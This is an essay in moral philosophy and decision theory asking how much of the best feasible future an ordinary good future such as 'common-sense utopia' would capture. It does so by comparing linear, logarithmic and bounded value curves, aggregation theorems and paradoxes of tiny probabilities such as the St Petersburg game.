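# Bounded and unbounded value: how much of the best possible future an ordinary good future would capture

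## How the value of a future is measured, and what a bound changes

Ethicists and decision theorists disagree about whether there is a limit to how good the world could be. On a bounded view of value, more happy people, more knowledge or more beauty may always make the world better, but the improvements shrink, and their total never exceeds a fixed limit. On an unbounded view, there is no such limit, and on the simplest unbounded views, doubling the amount of what is good doubles its value, however much there already is.

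Whether value is bounded hardly matters for everyday choices, but it matters for the long-run future, because a civilisation that spread through space could have vastly more resources than ours. A free and peaceful society that lasted for ages but never left the solar system would achieve nearly all the possible value if value levels off early, but only a tiny fraction of it if value grows in proportion to resources.

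Whether to prioritize survival or improving the future depends partly on how much of the best achievable value an ordinary good future would capture. MacAskill (2025) illustrates this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the long-run future. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value, and that the future after survival would be 10% as good as the best achievable one. Removing the whole risk of catastrophe would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best achievable value. Making the surviving future ideal would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If the surviving future would instead be 95% as good as the best, survival work could add 19% and improvement only 4%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on that percentage, and it is not obvious what it means to call one future 10% as good as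 another.

### A scale made from gambles

Most people can rank futures, but measuring how much better one is than another is harder. Knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not show whether B is closer in value to A or to C. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure these differences using gambles. If getting B for sure is exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B's value is 70% of the way from C's to A's.

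The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rests on four conditions. Completeness means that, of any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which is better. If a ranking meets all four conditions, one can assign each outcome a number so that the better gamble always has the higher probability-weighted average. The numbers are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature.

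Von Neumann and Morgenstern had a person's preferences in mind. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (August 2025), an essay in the same series by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, applies the theorem to a ranking of futures by how good they are. It assigns 0 to extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, and 1 to the best feasible future. A future in between has value p if getting it for sure is as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, since that gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A future worse than extinction has a negative value. For example, a future has value −1 if an even gamble between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

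A "best feasible" future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so that only one outcome in ten thousand would be better. The percentile comes from a well-informed probability distribution rather than the reader's current guess, because otherwise every piece of good news about the future would also raise the standard. Which future qualifies also depends on one's moral view. Someone who wants the cosmos full of happy minds and someone who wants most of it left as wilderness will assign the value 1 to very different futures.

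Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future *mostly-great* if its value is above 0.5, which means that having it for certain is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a future *near-best* if its value is above 0.9. These thresholds only mark points on the scale, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth just as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, which crosses one.

Some moral views do not fit on this scale, such as those on which certain pairs of futures are incomparable. It can also be unclear what a refusal of the coin toss shows. Someone might refuse because she thinks the best feasible future is less than twice as good as the one on offer, or because she thinks it reckless to stake everyone's existence on a toss, however good the prize. The scale is meant to measure only how good things are, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that one can consistently judge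 a gamble more valuable and still think it wrong to take, for instance because it imposes a huge risk on other people. This deals with caution as a rule of conduct, but not with caution that is part of how she judges the goodness of prospects. If that kind of caution satisfies the independence condition, the scale represents it as if it were a fact about the value of outcomes. If it does not, she has no scale of this kind. I think this is a limitation of the method rather than a refutation, but it means that, on this scale, "value levels off" and "large gambles on value are bad" are very nearly the same claim.

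### Common-sense utopia and the reach of a civilisation

A recurring example in this literature is the future Moorhouse and MacAskill call *common-sense utopia*. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system, and all are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering the world, people settle conflicts by bargaining rather than war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

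In a short summary of their essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the two authors offer a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a 10% chance of a truly best-case future, with extinction within a few hundred years otherwise. Their intuition, which they expect readers to share, strongly favours the utopia, though they go on to argue that the intuition is mistaken. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought paper, lowers the chance of the better future to 0.1% and also favours the utopia. Preferring the utopia to the 10% gamble implies only that its value is above 0.1, and preferring it to the 0.1% gamble only that it is above 0.001. To count it as mostly-great, one must also prefer it to the coin toss, which is a stronger judgement, though plenty of people would probably make it.

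The other end of the comparison depends on physics. Space is expanding, and on the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up, so even light leaving Earth today will only ever reach a limited set of galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) named the region within this limit the *affectable universe*. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, based on where the galaxies are now, and Ord estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Those galaxies are under 5% of the ones we can currently observe. Cosmologists call the boundary our event horizon, and according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. About three more galaxies cross it each year.

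Other calculations give similar figures. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, gets a radius of 16.6 billion light years, and Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, in *A Map of the Universe*, estimate that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. A round figure of 10^22 is therefore reasonable, but it is an upper limit on what a civilisation could settle. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth of the matter. Ord and Olson both assume that dark energy, which accelerates the universe's expansion, stays constant, but recent survey results described by Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, have put this in some doubt. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no finite limit on the galaxies within reach, though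 Ord suspects that usable resources would remain finite because matter decays and other civilisations would claim their share.

### The shapes value can take

Let n be the number of star systems that a civilisation puts to good use. Each view of value then corresponds to a curve showing the greatest value achievable with n systems, on a scale that runs from 0, when n is zero, to 1, when n is 10^22. On a *linear* view, the curve is a straight line, so value grows in proportion to n. A *concave* curve keeps rising, but each further system adds less than the one before. Some concave curves would rise past any level if there were enough stars, and others have a ceiling.

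Economists have a standard family of curves that covers all these cases: c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is usually a person's consumption and γ (gamma) sets how fast further units lose their worth. One more unit adds about c^(−γ), so doubling c divides the worth of the next unit by 2^γ. With γ = 0 the curve is a straight line. With γ = 1/2 it is twice the square root of c, which climbs for ever, though ever more slowly. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm takes its place; the logarithm has no ceiling either. Only above 1 does a ceiling appear. With γ = 2, for example, the formula gives −1/c, which rises towards zero and never gets there. (The minus sign is harmless, since the zero point is a free choice.)

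Three simple curves show how much the shape matters. The linear one is v = n/10^22. The logarithmic one is v = ln(1+n)/ln(1+10^22), where the added 1 gives an empty cosmos a value of zero. The bounded one is v = 1 − 2^(−n), where each additional star system halves the gap between v and its upper bound of 1.

| Star systems used well | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (common-sense utopia) | 10^−22 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
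| 4 | 4 × 10^−22 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 10^11 (roughly one large galaxy) | 10^−11 | 0.5 | just under 1 |
| 10^20 (1% of all stars) | 0.01 | 0.91 | just under 1 |
| 5 × 10^21 (half of all stars) | 0.5 | 0.99 | just under 1 |

On the linear curve, a mostly-great future requires more than half of all reachable stars. An excellent civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would be worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future. On the logarithmic curve, the same civilisation is about halfway to the best. On the bounded curve, one star system gets halfway, and four are enough for a near-best future.

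The effect of uncertainty about the number of stars depends heavily on how value is measured. If the true count is 10^21 or 10^23, the linear value of common-sense utopia rises or falls tenfold, respectively. Its logarithmic value only changes to 0.0143 or 0.0131, and its bounded value stays the same.

Whether value has a ceiling does not by itself determine how much of the best possible future an ordinary good future would capture. If value grows as the logarithm of the number of stars, it has no ceiling, yet a billionth of one per cent of the stars already supplies about half the value. A ceiling can also be too high to make a difference. If v = 1 − 2^(−n/10^30), where n is the number of star systems, all 10^22 systems together yield less than a hundred-millionth of the maximum value, and over that range the curve is indistinguishable from a straight line. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds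 a further constraint. If the ceiling is to make most surviving futures nearly equal in value while still leaving the long-run future a great deal to offer, it must be low enough for most of those futures to come close to it, and high enough that the present world has not already done so.

The γ family shows how sensitive the answer is in between. If we replace c with 1+n, where n is the number of star systems, and rescale the curve to run from 0 to 1, we can calculate how many systems give half the value. That number is a quarter of all star systems for γ = 0.5, about one in a thousand (10^19) for γ = 0.9, 10^11 for γ = 1, a little under a thousand systems for γ = 1.1, and one system for γ = 2. Nobody has a moral intuition fine enough to tell 0.9 from 1.1, yet reaching half the value takes tens of millions of galaxies at 0.9 and a small cluster of stars at 1.1.

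The unit matters as well. Counting in galaxies of 10^11 stars instead of single systems would move the logarithmic halfway mark from one galaxy to about 300,000. Anyone who holds a concave view therefore needs to explain where value starts to level off, because saying that value is logarithmic does not specify this.

Moorhouse and MacAskill largely set aside concave views without a ceiling. They think these views share most of the theoretical problems of bounded views and are also open to fanaticism, the willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. They may be right that this makes such views less plausible. But the logarithmic view still matters for how much an ordinary good future captures, because it makes a single well-run galaxy about half as good as the best possible future, which is very different from the linear result.

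### Less useful resources, or goods that count for less

The curve can flatten for two reasons, which discussions of the subject often conflate. The value of a future can be written as f(w(n)), where w(n) is the total wellbeing that n star systems support and f turns wellbeing into value. The curve may flatten because w does, so that the tenth star system supports fewer good lives than the first. Whether that happens is a question of engineering, economics and physics. The curve may also flatten because f does, which is the ethical claim that the tenth system's lives add less to the value of the whole even if they are as numerous and as good as the first's.

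*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a clear example of the ethical kind, *bounded total utilitarianism*. This view adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, then applies a function f that always rises with the sum but has an upper limit. A person born into a crowded cosmos enjoys her life as much as she would in an empty one, but her existence improves the world by less.

A second umbrella is much less useful to its owner than the first, but it is less clear that usefulness diminishes in a similar way at cosmic scales. Large enough regions of the universe are much alike, so a second billion galaxies should support about as much wellbeing as the first, and Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that they would. Olson considers an exception, an agent whose goals concern only its home galaxy and which wants distant matter for what it can send back. Because space is expanding, nothing sent from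 beyond a certain distance would ever arrive, so settling beyond that distance would gain the agent nothing. For a civilisation spreading at nearly the speed of light, that region is seven-eighths of the total volume it could reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a stranger exception, a utilitarian who hoped to create infinite value. This utilitarian would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to the chance of success.

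The distinction affects what evidence could change one's mind. A discovery in physics or a better technology can straighten a curve that bends because resources run out of uses, but not one that bends because additional good lives count for less. The relevant evidence about the second kind of curve is moral argument and considered judgement about cases.

### Fussy and easygoing views

*No Easy Eutopia* also calls a view *fussy* if few of the likely futures are mostly-great by its standard, and *easygoing* if many are. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the range of futures that could follow if humanity survives, and suppose that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes as such. If mostly-great futures have a probability of, say, under 1% on that supposition, the view is fussy. Because the definition assumes no extra effort, a mostly-great future may be likely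 even on a fussy view, if people in the future work out what is best and aim for it.

How fussy a view is depends on facts as well as on the shape of its curve. The view with the logarithmic curve, which reaches its halfway mark at one large galaxy, is easygoing if surviving civilisations usually settle many galaxies and use them well, but fussy if they usually stay at home.

Quality also matters, because the n in these formulas counts only star systems in good use. Suppose a civilisation settles everything within reach but gets a tenth of the possible good out of each system. On the linear curve its future is worth 0.1, and it cannot expand further to make up the loss. On the bounded curve it needs forty systems instead of four to become near-best, which is easy for a civilisation of that size. A bounded future can therefore be near-best despite waste, but not necessarily despite harm. If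 some of the systems contain suffering, the result depends on how bad things are weighed against good ones.

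## The axioms that make value proportional to resources

Defending a linear view requires showing that f, the function from wellbeing to value, is a straight line and that wellbeing grows in proportion to resources. The usual argument starts with premises about lives, which imply that the better of two futures is the one with the larger sum of wellbeing. Premises about risk then make value proportional to that sum, and a claim about the physical universe makes the sum proportional to the number of star systems. Anyone who thinks common-sense utopia captures most of the achievable value has to reject at least one of these claims, and some are much easier to give up than others.

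### From separate lives to a sum

Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* defines impartiality as the condition that the value of a life does not depend intrinsically on when or where it occurs. Without this condition, value could level off just because distant galaxies take so long to reach. Even a discount of one part in a million per year would give a life in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, at most about 8% of the weight of a life today, and a life a billion light years away almost none.

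Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) argue against such discounts in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*. Suppose a woman could be born now or in a thousand years, equally well off either way, and nobody else is affected. By the Pareto principle, the two histories are equally good because everyone is equally well off in both, but a discount makes the history with the later birth worse. The argument assumes that the same person could have been born at either time, which some philosophers deny.

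A more basic objection is that merely possible people should not count at all. *Utilitarianism* (2026), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, makes this objection on historical grounds, arguing that the classical utilitarians cared about the existing population and the children who would actually be born, not about hypothetical extra people who might raise the total. Someone who agrees does not need a ceiling on value, because on this view filling more star systems with people does not make the future better. But then failing to create the people of common-sense utopia is no loss either, and it is hard to say why that future is so much better than extinction.

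The next premise is separability, which Blackorby and colleagues propose in the form of *existence independence*: the ranking of two futures must not depend on the wellbeing, or even the existence, of people who are equally well off in both. In one of their examples, a parent can either spend her resources on a disabled child, who will then have a lifetime wellbeing of 5, or have a second child as well, in which case the children will have 0 and 6. The parent has 6 in both cases. Average utilitarianism, which ranks futures by average wellbeing, makes the better choice depend on the wellbeing of the mathematician Euclid. If his wellbeing was 4, the first option has the higher average, by 5 to 4. If it was −10, the second does, by 1/2 to 1/3. Their other example is a space colony that has lost all contact with Earth. The colonists should be able to work out what is best without knowing how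 many people still live on Earth.

Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, first described the family of rankings to which this leads. The full result also needs strong Pareto (a future is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, with the same people in both), continuity (no sudden jumps from better to worse as wellbeing changes), and anonymity (it does not matter who has which life). Finally, there must be a *critical level*, the wellbeing at which adding a person makes a future neither better nor worse. The only rankings that satisfy all these conditions order futures by the sum, over everyone who ever lives, of

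φ(u) − φ(c),

where u is a person's lifetime wellbeing, c is the critical level and φ is some continuous function that rises with u.

The proof starts with a fixed set of people. Because every group is separable from the rest, a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960 allows each life to be scored on its own and the scores added. To compare populations of different sizes, the proof then adds people at the critical level c to the smaller population until the numbers match. By definition, adding them doesn't change the population's value, and existence independence guarantees that c is the same whoever else exists. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, reach the same family from a premise that applies only to the dead, that their wellbeing has no bearing on which future is better. Wilkinson cites the philosophers John Broome and Teruji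 Thomas for further defences of adding up lives.

If φ is a straight line and c is zero, the formula is total utilitarianism. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, use a φ that flattens as wellbeing rises. Critical-level views set c above zero, which avoids the repugnant conclusion that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. On both views, value is still proportional to the number of lives at a given level of wellbeing, because φ applies to each person's wellbeing rather than to the size of the population. A high critical level may favour fewer and better lives on each planet, but two planets used in the best way still contribute twice as much value as one.

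Separability has a good deal of intuitive support in cases like Euclid's, though perhaps not in every case. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) think that ancient Egyptians and unreachable aliens are equally irrelevant to whether someone today should have a child, but that one can agree with this without accepting separability in every case. An egalitarian might care about inequality between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community, and for her the neighbours' wellbeing does matter. This exception is important for social policy, but it does little to change how value grows with resources at cosmic scale. People in galaxies a billion light years apart have no such relationship, and adding up the value of distant regions requires only separability between those regions.

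### Why a sum is not yet a straight line

All of these premises concern futures that are certain to come about, and they do not determine the shape of the value curve. If a sum S ranks these futures correctly, so does any function that always rises with S, such as the bounded function v = 1 − 2^(−S).

Bounded total utilitarianism therefore satisfies existence independence, Pareto and the theorem's other conditions. Its supporters agree with ordinary total utilitarians about Euclid, the colonists and whether a large population of modest lives is better than a small one of splendid lives. They disagree only about gambles. Suppose we must choose between S = 1 for certain and an even chance of S = 3 or S = 0. The total utilitarian takes the gamble, which has an expected sum of 1.5. The bounded total utilitarian takes the certain option, because it is worth 0.5 on the bounded curve and the gamble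 is worth 0.44.

A future's value is defined by which gambles are exactly as good as it, so the disagreement about how much value common-sense utopia captures is entirely a disagreement about gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that linear views, and only linear views, are separable in resources. That is true of the amounts of value that different regions contribute, but a bounded view can be just as separable in how it ranks futures that are certain to happen. The Euclid case alone is not evidence for a linear view over a bounded one.

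### Harsanyi's premise about risk

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, remark that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi argued for it. His theorem, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), concerns a fixed group of people. It assumes that what is good for each person and what is good overall both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. It also extends the Pareto principle to gambles, so that two gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. If everyone counts equally, the weights are the same.

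A coin toss shows how the Pareto premise straightens the curve. Suppose a gamble yields total wellbeing a on heads and b on tails. Only totals matter for sure futures, so we can let Ann have all of a on heads, with Bob at zero, and let Bob have all of b on tails, with Ann at zero. Now move Bob's good fortune from tails to heads. He still has an even chance of b, and nothing has changed for Ann, so the new gamble must be as good as the old one. But it yields a + b on heads and nothing on tails. If an empty total has value zero, it follows that

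v(a) + v(b) = v(a + b)

for any a and b, and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines.

Someone who keeps the bounded curve must therefore sometimes prefer a gamble that is worse for everyone. Suppose two gambles depend on a coin toss. In the first, Ann and Bob each get 1.1 on heads and nothing on tails. In the second, Ann gets 1 on heads and Bob gets 1 on tails. Each of them is better off with the first gamble, which offers an even chance of 1.1 instead of an even chance of 1. But the bounded curve v = 1 − 2^(−S), where S is the total, values the first gamble at only 0.39 and the second at 0.5, because the second yields a total of 1 whichever way the coin lands.

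Many egalitarians also reject the Pareto premise, for reasons that the economist Roger Myerson illustrated in 1981 with a similar case. If the prize is 1 in both gambles, each person's prospects are identical, but some writers prefer the gamble in which Ann and Bob win or lose together, because it never leaves them unequal. A defender of a bound cannot use this reason, because her curve favours the gamble in which exactly one of them wins. She might instead argue that it is bad to stake the whole world on one toss, even if no individual runs a greater risk. Many people do seem to feel this about extinction. I think the central question in the dispute over Harsanyi's argument is whether this feeling survives once one sees that acting on it can go against the interests of every person.

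Settling galaxies would change who exists, so the argument also needs to cover more than a fixed group of people. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, extend it to populations of variable size without assuming expected utility theory for individuals or society. Their central axiom applies only to people who are certain to exist. Roughly, one gamble is better than another if it gives such people at least as high a chance of reaching every level of wellbeing, gives one of them a higher chance of reaching some level, and leaves everybody else unaffected. Their example again uses Ann and Bob and two equally likely states, here heads and tails. The last column adds the value on the bounded curve.

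| | Heads | Tails | Bounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7, Ann never exists | 0.87 |
| Second gamble | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1, Ann never exists | 0.75 |

Nothing changes for Ann, but Bob swaps an even chance of 7 or 1 for an even chance of 9 or 1, so the axiom implies that the second gamble is better. Average utilitarianism and the bounded curve both rank the first gamble higher. Gustafsson and colleagues prove that, given this axiom and some modest conditions, including that a gamble is better if its outcome is better in every state, gambles must be ranked by the expected sum of φ(u) − φ(c). Bounded total utilitarianism meets all the other conditions, so its supporters have to reject this axiom.

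The axiom is weaker than Harsanyi's premise. It doesn't involve comparing existing with not existing, and on its own it allows either answer in Myerson's case, although the full set of axioms implies that the two gambles are equally good. Of the other conditions, the most contestable is probably that any two sure futures can be compared, even if their populations differ in size. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute this, but reply that without it we could not even say that climate mitigation is better than severe warming, since different people would exist in each future.

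Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent how a person ranks gambles and may not measure how well off she is. If they are right, the theorem yields a sum of curved functions of wellbeing, one for each person, which is awkward for a utilitarian. But the sum still doubles when the number of equally good lives doubles, so their objection doesn't count against value being linear in resources.

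Loosening the premises a little doesn't help much either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that, in a fixed group, small violations of the Pareto premise still lead to a ranking close to a weighted sum, so a value curve that flattens sharply must violate the premise by a wide margin. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) gives a version of the theorem that assumes neither continuity nor completeness. People's contributions still add up, but each person's utility may be an array of numbers instead of a single number, in which case a scale from 0 to 1 no longer captures everything that matters.

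The premises are more open to challenge when gambles have no worst or best outcome. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states Harsanyi's theorem for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the distant future supports a probability distribution spread so widely over huge positive and negative sums that the expected sum is undefined. If so, expected value theory cannot rank any real option above any other. A suitably curved function of the sum would avoid this problem without changing the ranking of futures that are certain, which is some reason to abandon linearity. Wilkinson considers this solution but prefers to keep value linear in the sum and strengthen expected value theory so that it can compare such prospects.

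### From wellbeing to star systems

Let W(n) be the largest sum of wellbeing that n star systems can support. Because the universe is nearly uniform at large scales, a civilisation could copy the best use of one region in a second region like it, so W(2n) is at least twice W(n). If the regions do not interact, W(2n) is also at most twice W(n), because neither region can support more than W(n). Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that on a linear view some arrangement of matter, whether as large as a planet or as small as a computer the size of a sugar cube, is the most efficient, and that the best outcome contains as many copies of it as possible.

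The assumption that regions do not interact is false for neighbouring ones. A larger civilisation gains from specialisation and trade, so value might at first grow faster than resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that these gains run out at large enough scales. The limits Olson calculated make their assumption plausible, since the outer parts of a fast-expanding civilisation could send nothing back to where it began.

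Moorhouse and MacAskill list two ways, besides the search for infinite value, that a total utilitarian might still face diminishing returns. One is *acausal trade*, in which civilisations that cannot communicate cooperate. Each does something the others value because it expects those who reason in the same way to reciprocate. The other is trade with whoever is running our world, if it is a computer simulation. Our civilisation would trade first with the most valuable partners or the likeliest simulators, and the partners might control far more resources than we ever could. Most of what is at stake would then be settled before we used the last galaxies.

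All three exceptions make W nonlinear and leave f linear, so they depend on facts that nobody can check. They also do little to raise common-sense utopia's share of the best possible value, because its inhabitants are not devoting themselves to any of these projects. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual to do well by these standards. If infinite value is possible, more is still better under some ways of representing it, which would bring back the original linear view with larger numbers.

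### Astronomical waste

The best-known application of linear value is Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many lives we lose by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. With technology that engineers have at least outlined, each star could power about 10^42 computing operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. Together, these figures give room for 10^38 simulated human lives per century, or about 10^29 for each second of delay. If only biological people count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

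Bostrom concludes from this that a utilitarian should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses at most about 1% of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over ten million years. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, later writers have mostly used the phrase for the value lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly, rather than by delay.

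Someone can prefer safety to speed without holding a linear view. If value levels off, losing the last 1% of resources reduces value by less than 1%, so delay matters even less. On the logarithmic curve, someone almost certain of survival could give up about 40% of the stars to gain one percentage point of safety. The claim that survival outweighs practically every other moral concern because of the number of lives at stake does require linearity, or something close to it. On the bounded curve, for example, the whole reachable universe is worth only two common-sense utopias.

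Bostrom states two conditions: one person's welfare must not count for less because many others are also happy, and welfare must not count for less because it comes later. He adds that neither condition has to hold perfectly. Part of the good might be diversity, which increases ever more slowly as the population grows, as long as some significant part of the good still adds up across people and over time.

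At this scale, the linear part can outweigh the bounded part even if it starts out very small. Suppose value is the sum of a bounded part, which common-sense utopia achieves in full, and a linear part, which in that utopia is only a millionth as large. Across 10^22 star systems, the linear part is then 10^16 times as large as the bounded part, and the utopia is worth almost nothing by comparison. The utopia would remain mostly-great only if the linear part made up less than about one part in 10^22 of its value. So a person who finds both kinds of value plausible, and adds them together at a rate that seems reasonable in one solar system, ends up with a linear view for practical purposes.

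## Paradoxes of tiny probabilities as an argument for a bound

The premises that make value proportional to wellbeing set no limit on how valuable a future could be. Many decision theorists consider this an objection to those premises, because without a limit, even a tiny chance of a large enough prize can outweigh any certain good.

### The St Petersburg game

In the *St Petersburg game*, a dealer tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays the player 2^n dollars, where n is the number of tosses. The chance of winning 2 dollars is 1/2, of winning 4 dollars 1/4, of winning 8 dollars 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize therefore adds exactly one dollar to the expected winnings:

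(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, so a player who cares only about expected winnings should pay any price to play, although three times out of four she will win 4 dollars or less.

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes two solutions that the mathematician Gabriel Cramér offered in 1728. One put a ceiling on the value of money, on the grounds that a sensible person has no more use for twenty million coins than for ten million. The other used a concave curve, with the value of money growing as its square root. On that curve, Cramér's version of the game, which pays half as much as the one above, is worth about 2.9 coins. In 1738 Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic curve, which makes the game above worth 4 dollars if we ignore what the player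 already owns.

A concave curve without a ceiling avoids the paradox only until the prizes are raised, as the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. Suppose the prizes are 10^2, 10^4, 10^8, 10^16, …. Their base-10 logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16, …, and the sum is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. For the square root, prizes of 4^n have the same effect. If a curve has no ceiling, then for each n some prize is worth at least 2^n, and a game with those prizes has no finite expected value. Only a ceiling blocks every version of the paradox, because if value can never exceed M, no game can be worth more than M.

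The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this game is lying, because no bank could cover the largest prizes. But if there is any chance that the offer is genuine, the expected value is still infinite. The same is true if the prizes are lives or star systems. A physical limit on resources fully removes the problem only for someone who is certain of the limit.

### What goes wrong without a ceiling

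*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions do not require utility to be bounded as long as gambles have finitely many outcomes. Unbounded utility conflicts with the conditions when the theory also has to rank games like St Petersburg. Suppose future B is better than future A. Continuity, one of the conditions, requires some mixture of A and the St Petersburg game to be exactly as good as B. But any chance of the game above zero, however small, makes the mixture better than B, and a zero chance leaves just A, which is worse. Continuity therefore fails, which is why the economist Kenneth Arrow held that a rational person's utility must be bounded.

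Another option is to drop the requirement that a theory rank every gamble. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker 1993) replaces the usual conditions with ones that allow unbounded utility and still cover any gamble with a finite expected value. The theory then no longer applies to the St Petersburg game.

The difficulty arises even if value is not measured with numbers. Paul Christiano's post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction from two assumptions about which gambles are better. The first is that there is an endless series of outcomes X1, X2, X4, and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that each outcome is worse than an even chance of the next one or a baseline X0. The second assumption is dominance, which is the principle that replacing every part of a gamble with something better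 makes the whole gamble better.

Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of X0, a 1/4 chance of X1, a 1/8 chance of X2, and so on. Replace X0 with an even chance of X1 or X0, replace X1 with an even chance of X2 or X0, and continue down the list. Every replacement is an improvement. But the new gamble has a 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 chance of X0, a 1/4 chance of X1, a 1/8 chance of X2, and so on. This is the original gamble, so it is better than itself.

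If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough. Suppose the payoffs are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the first payoff with the second and the third with the fourth, every pair has a negative expected value, so the gamble seems worse than nothing. If we leave the first payoff alone and pair the second with the third, every part has a positive expected value, so the gamble seems better than nothing. Christiano considers a ceiling the easiest solution, but adds that someone who cares about outcomes without limit can't simply decide to stop.

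*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes what happens to a person who acts on such preferences. Lin values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket. Someone offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket for a second, independent game, and she spends $50 travelling to make the swap. When she arrives, she learns that the second game has finished and its ticket pays $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and has lost the $50. She could have predicted this, because she would have refused the swap whatever the second ticket turned out to pay.

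Lin violates the principle that if one option is better than another given every possible answer to some question, it is better before one knows the answer. Russell and Isaacs prove that any complete, transitive ranking that obeys this principle for questions with infinitely many answers can be represented by either a bounded scale or an ordered list of bounded scales. Each later scale in the list only breaks ties on the earlier ones. A single ceiling is therefore sufficient but not necessary, since some goods may be infinitely better than others. But no good can keep doubling in value for ever, so value cannot double with every doubling of the population.

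Russell and Isaacs are unsure what to make of their result. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee's objection that if utility is bounded, there must be some date so distant that one should trade a thousand years of bliss starting then for a Snickers bar today. They find this strange, and even stranger when other people's lives are at stake.

### The devil's trades

A similar problem arises with gambles that have only two outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She agrees, and he offers more trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with probability 0.999^50,000, less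 than one in 10^21, and she dies soon afterwards.

Each trade looks like an improvement, but making all of them looks disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory implies at least one of three things. The first is *recklessness*, the view that for any sure good, however great, and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize at that probability is better. The second is *timidity*, the view that at some point even a slight reduction in the chance of a prize outweighs any increase in its size. The third is that "better than" is not transitive, so every ticket can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

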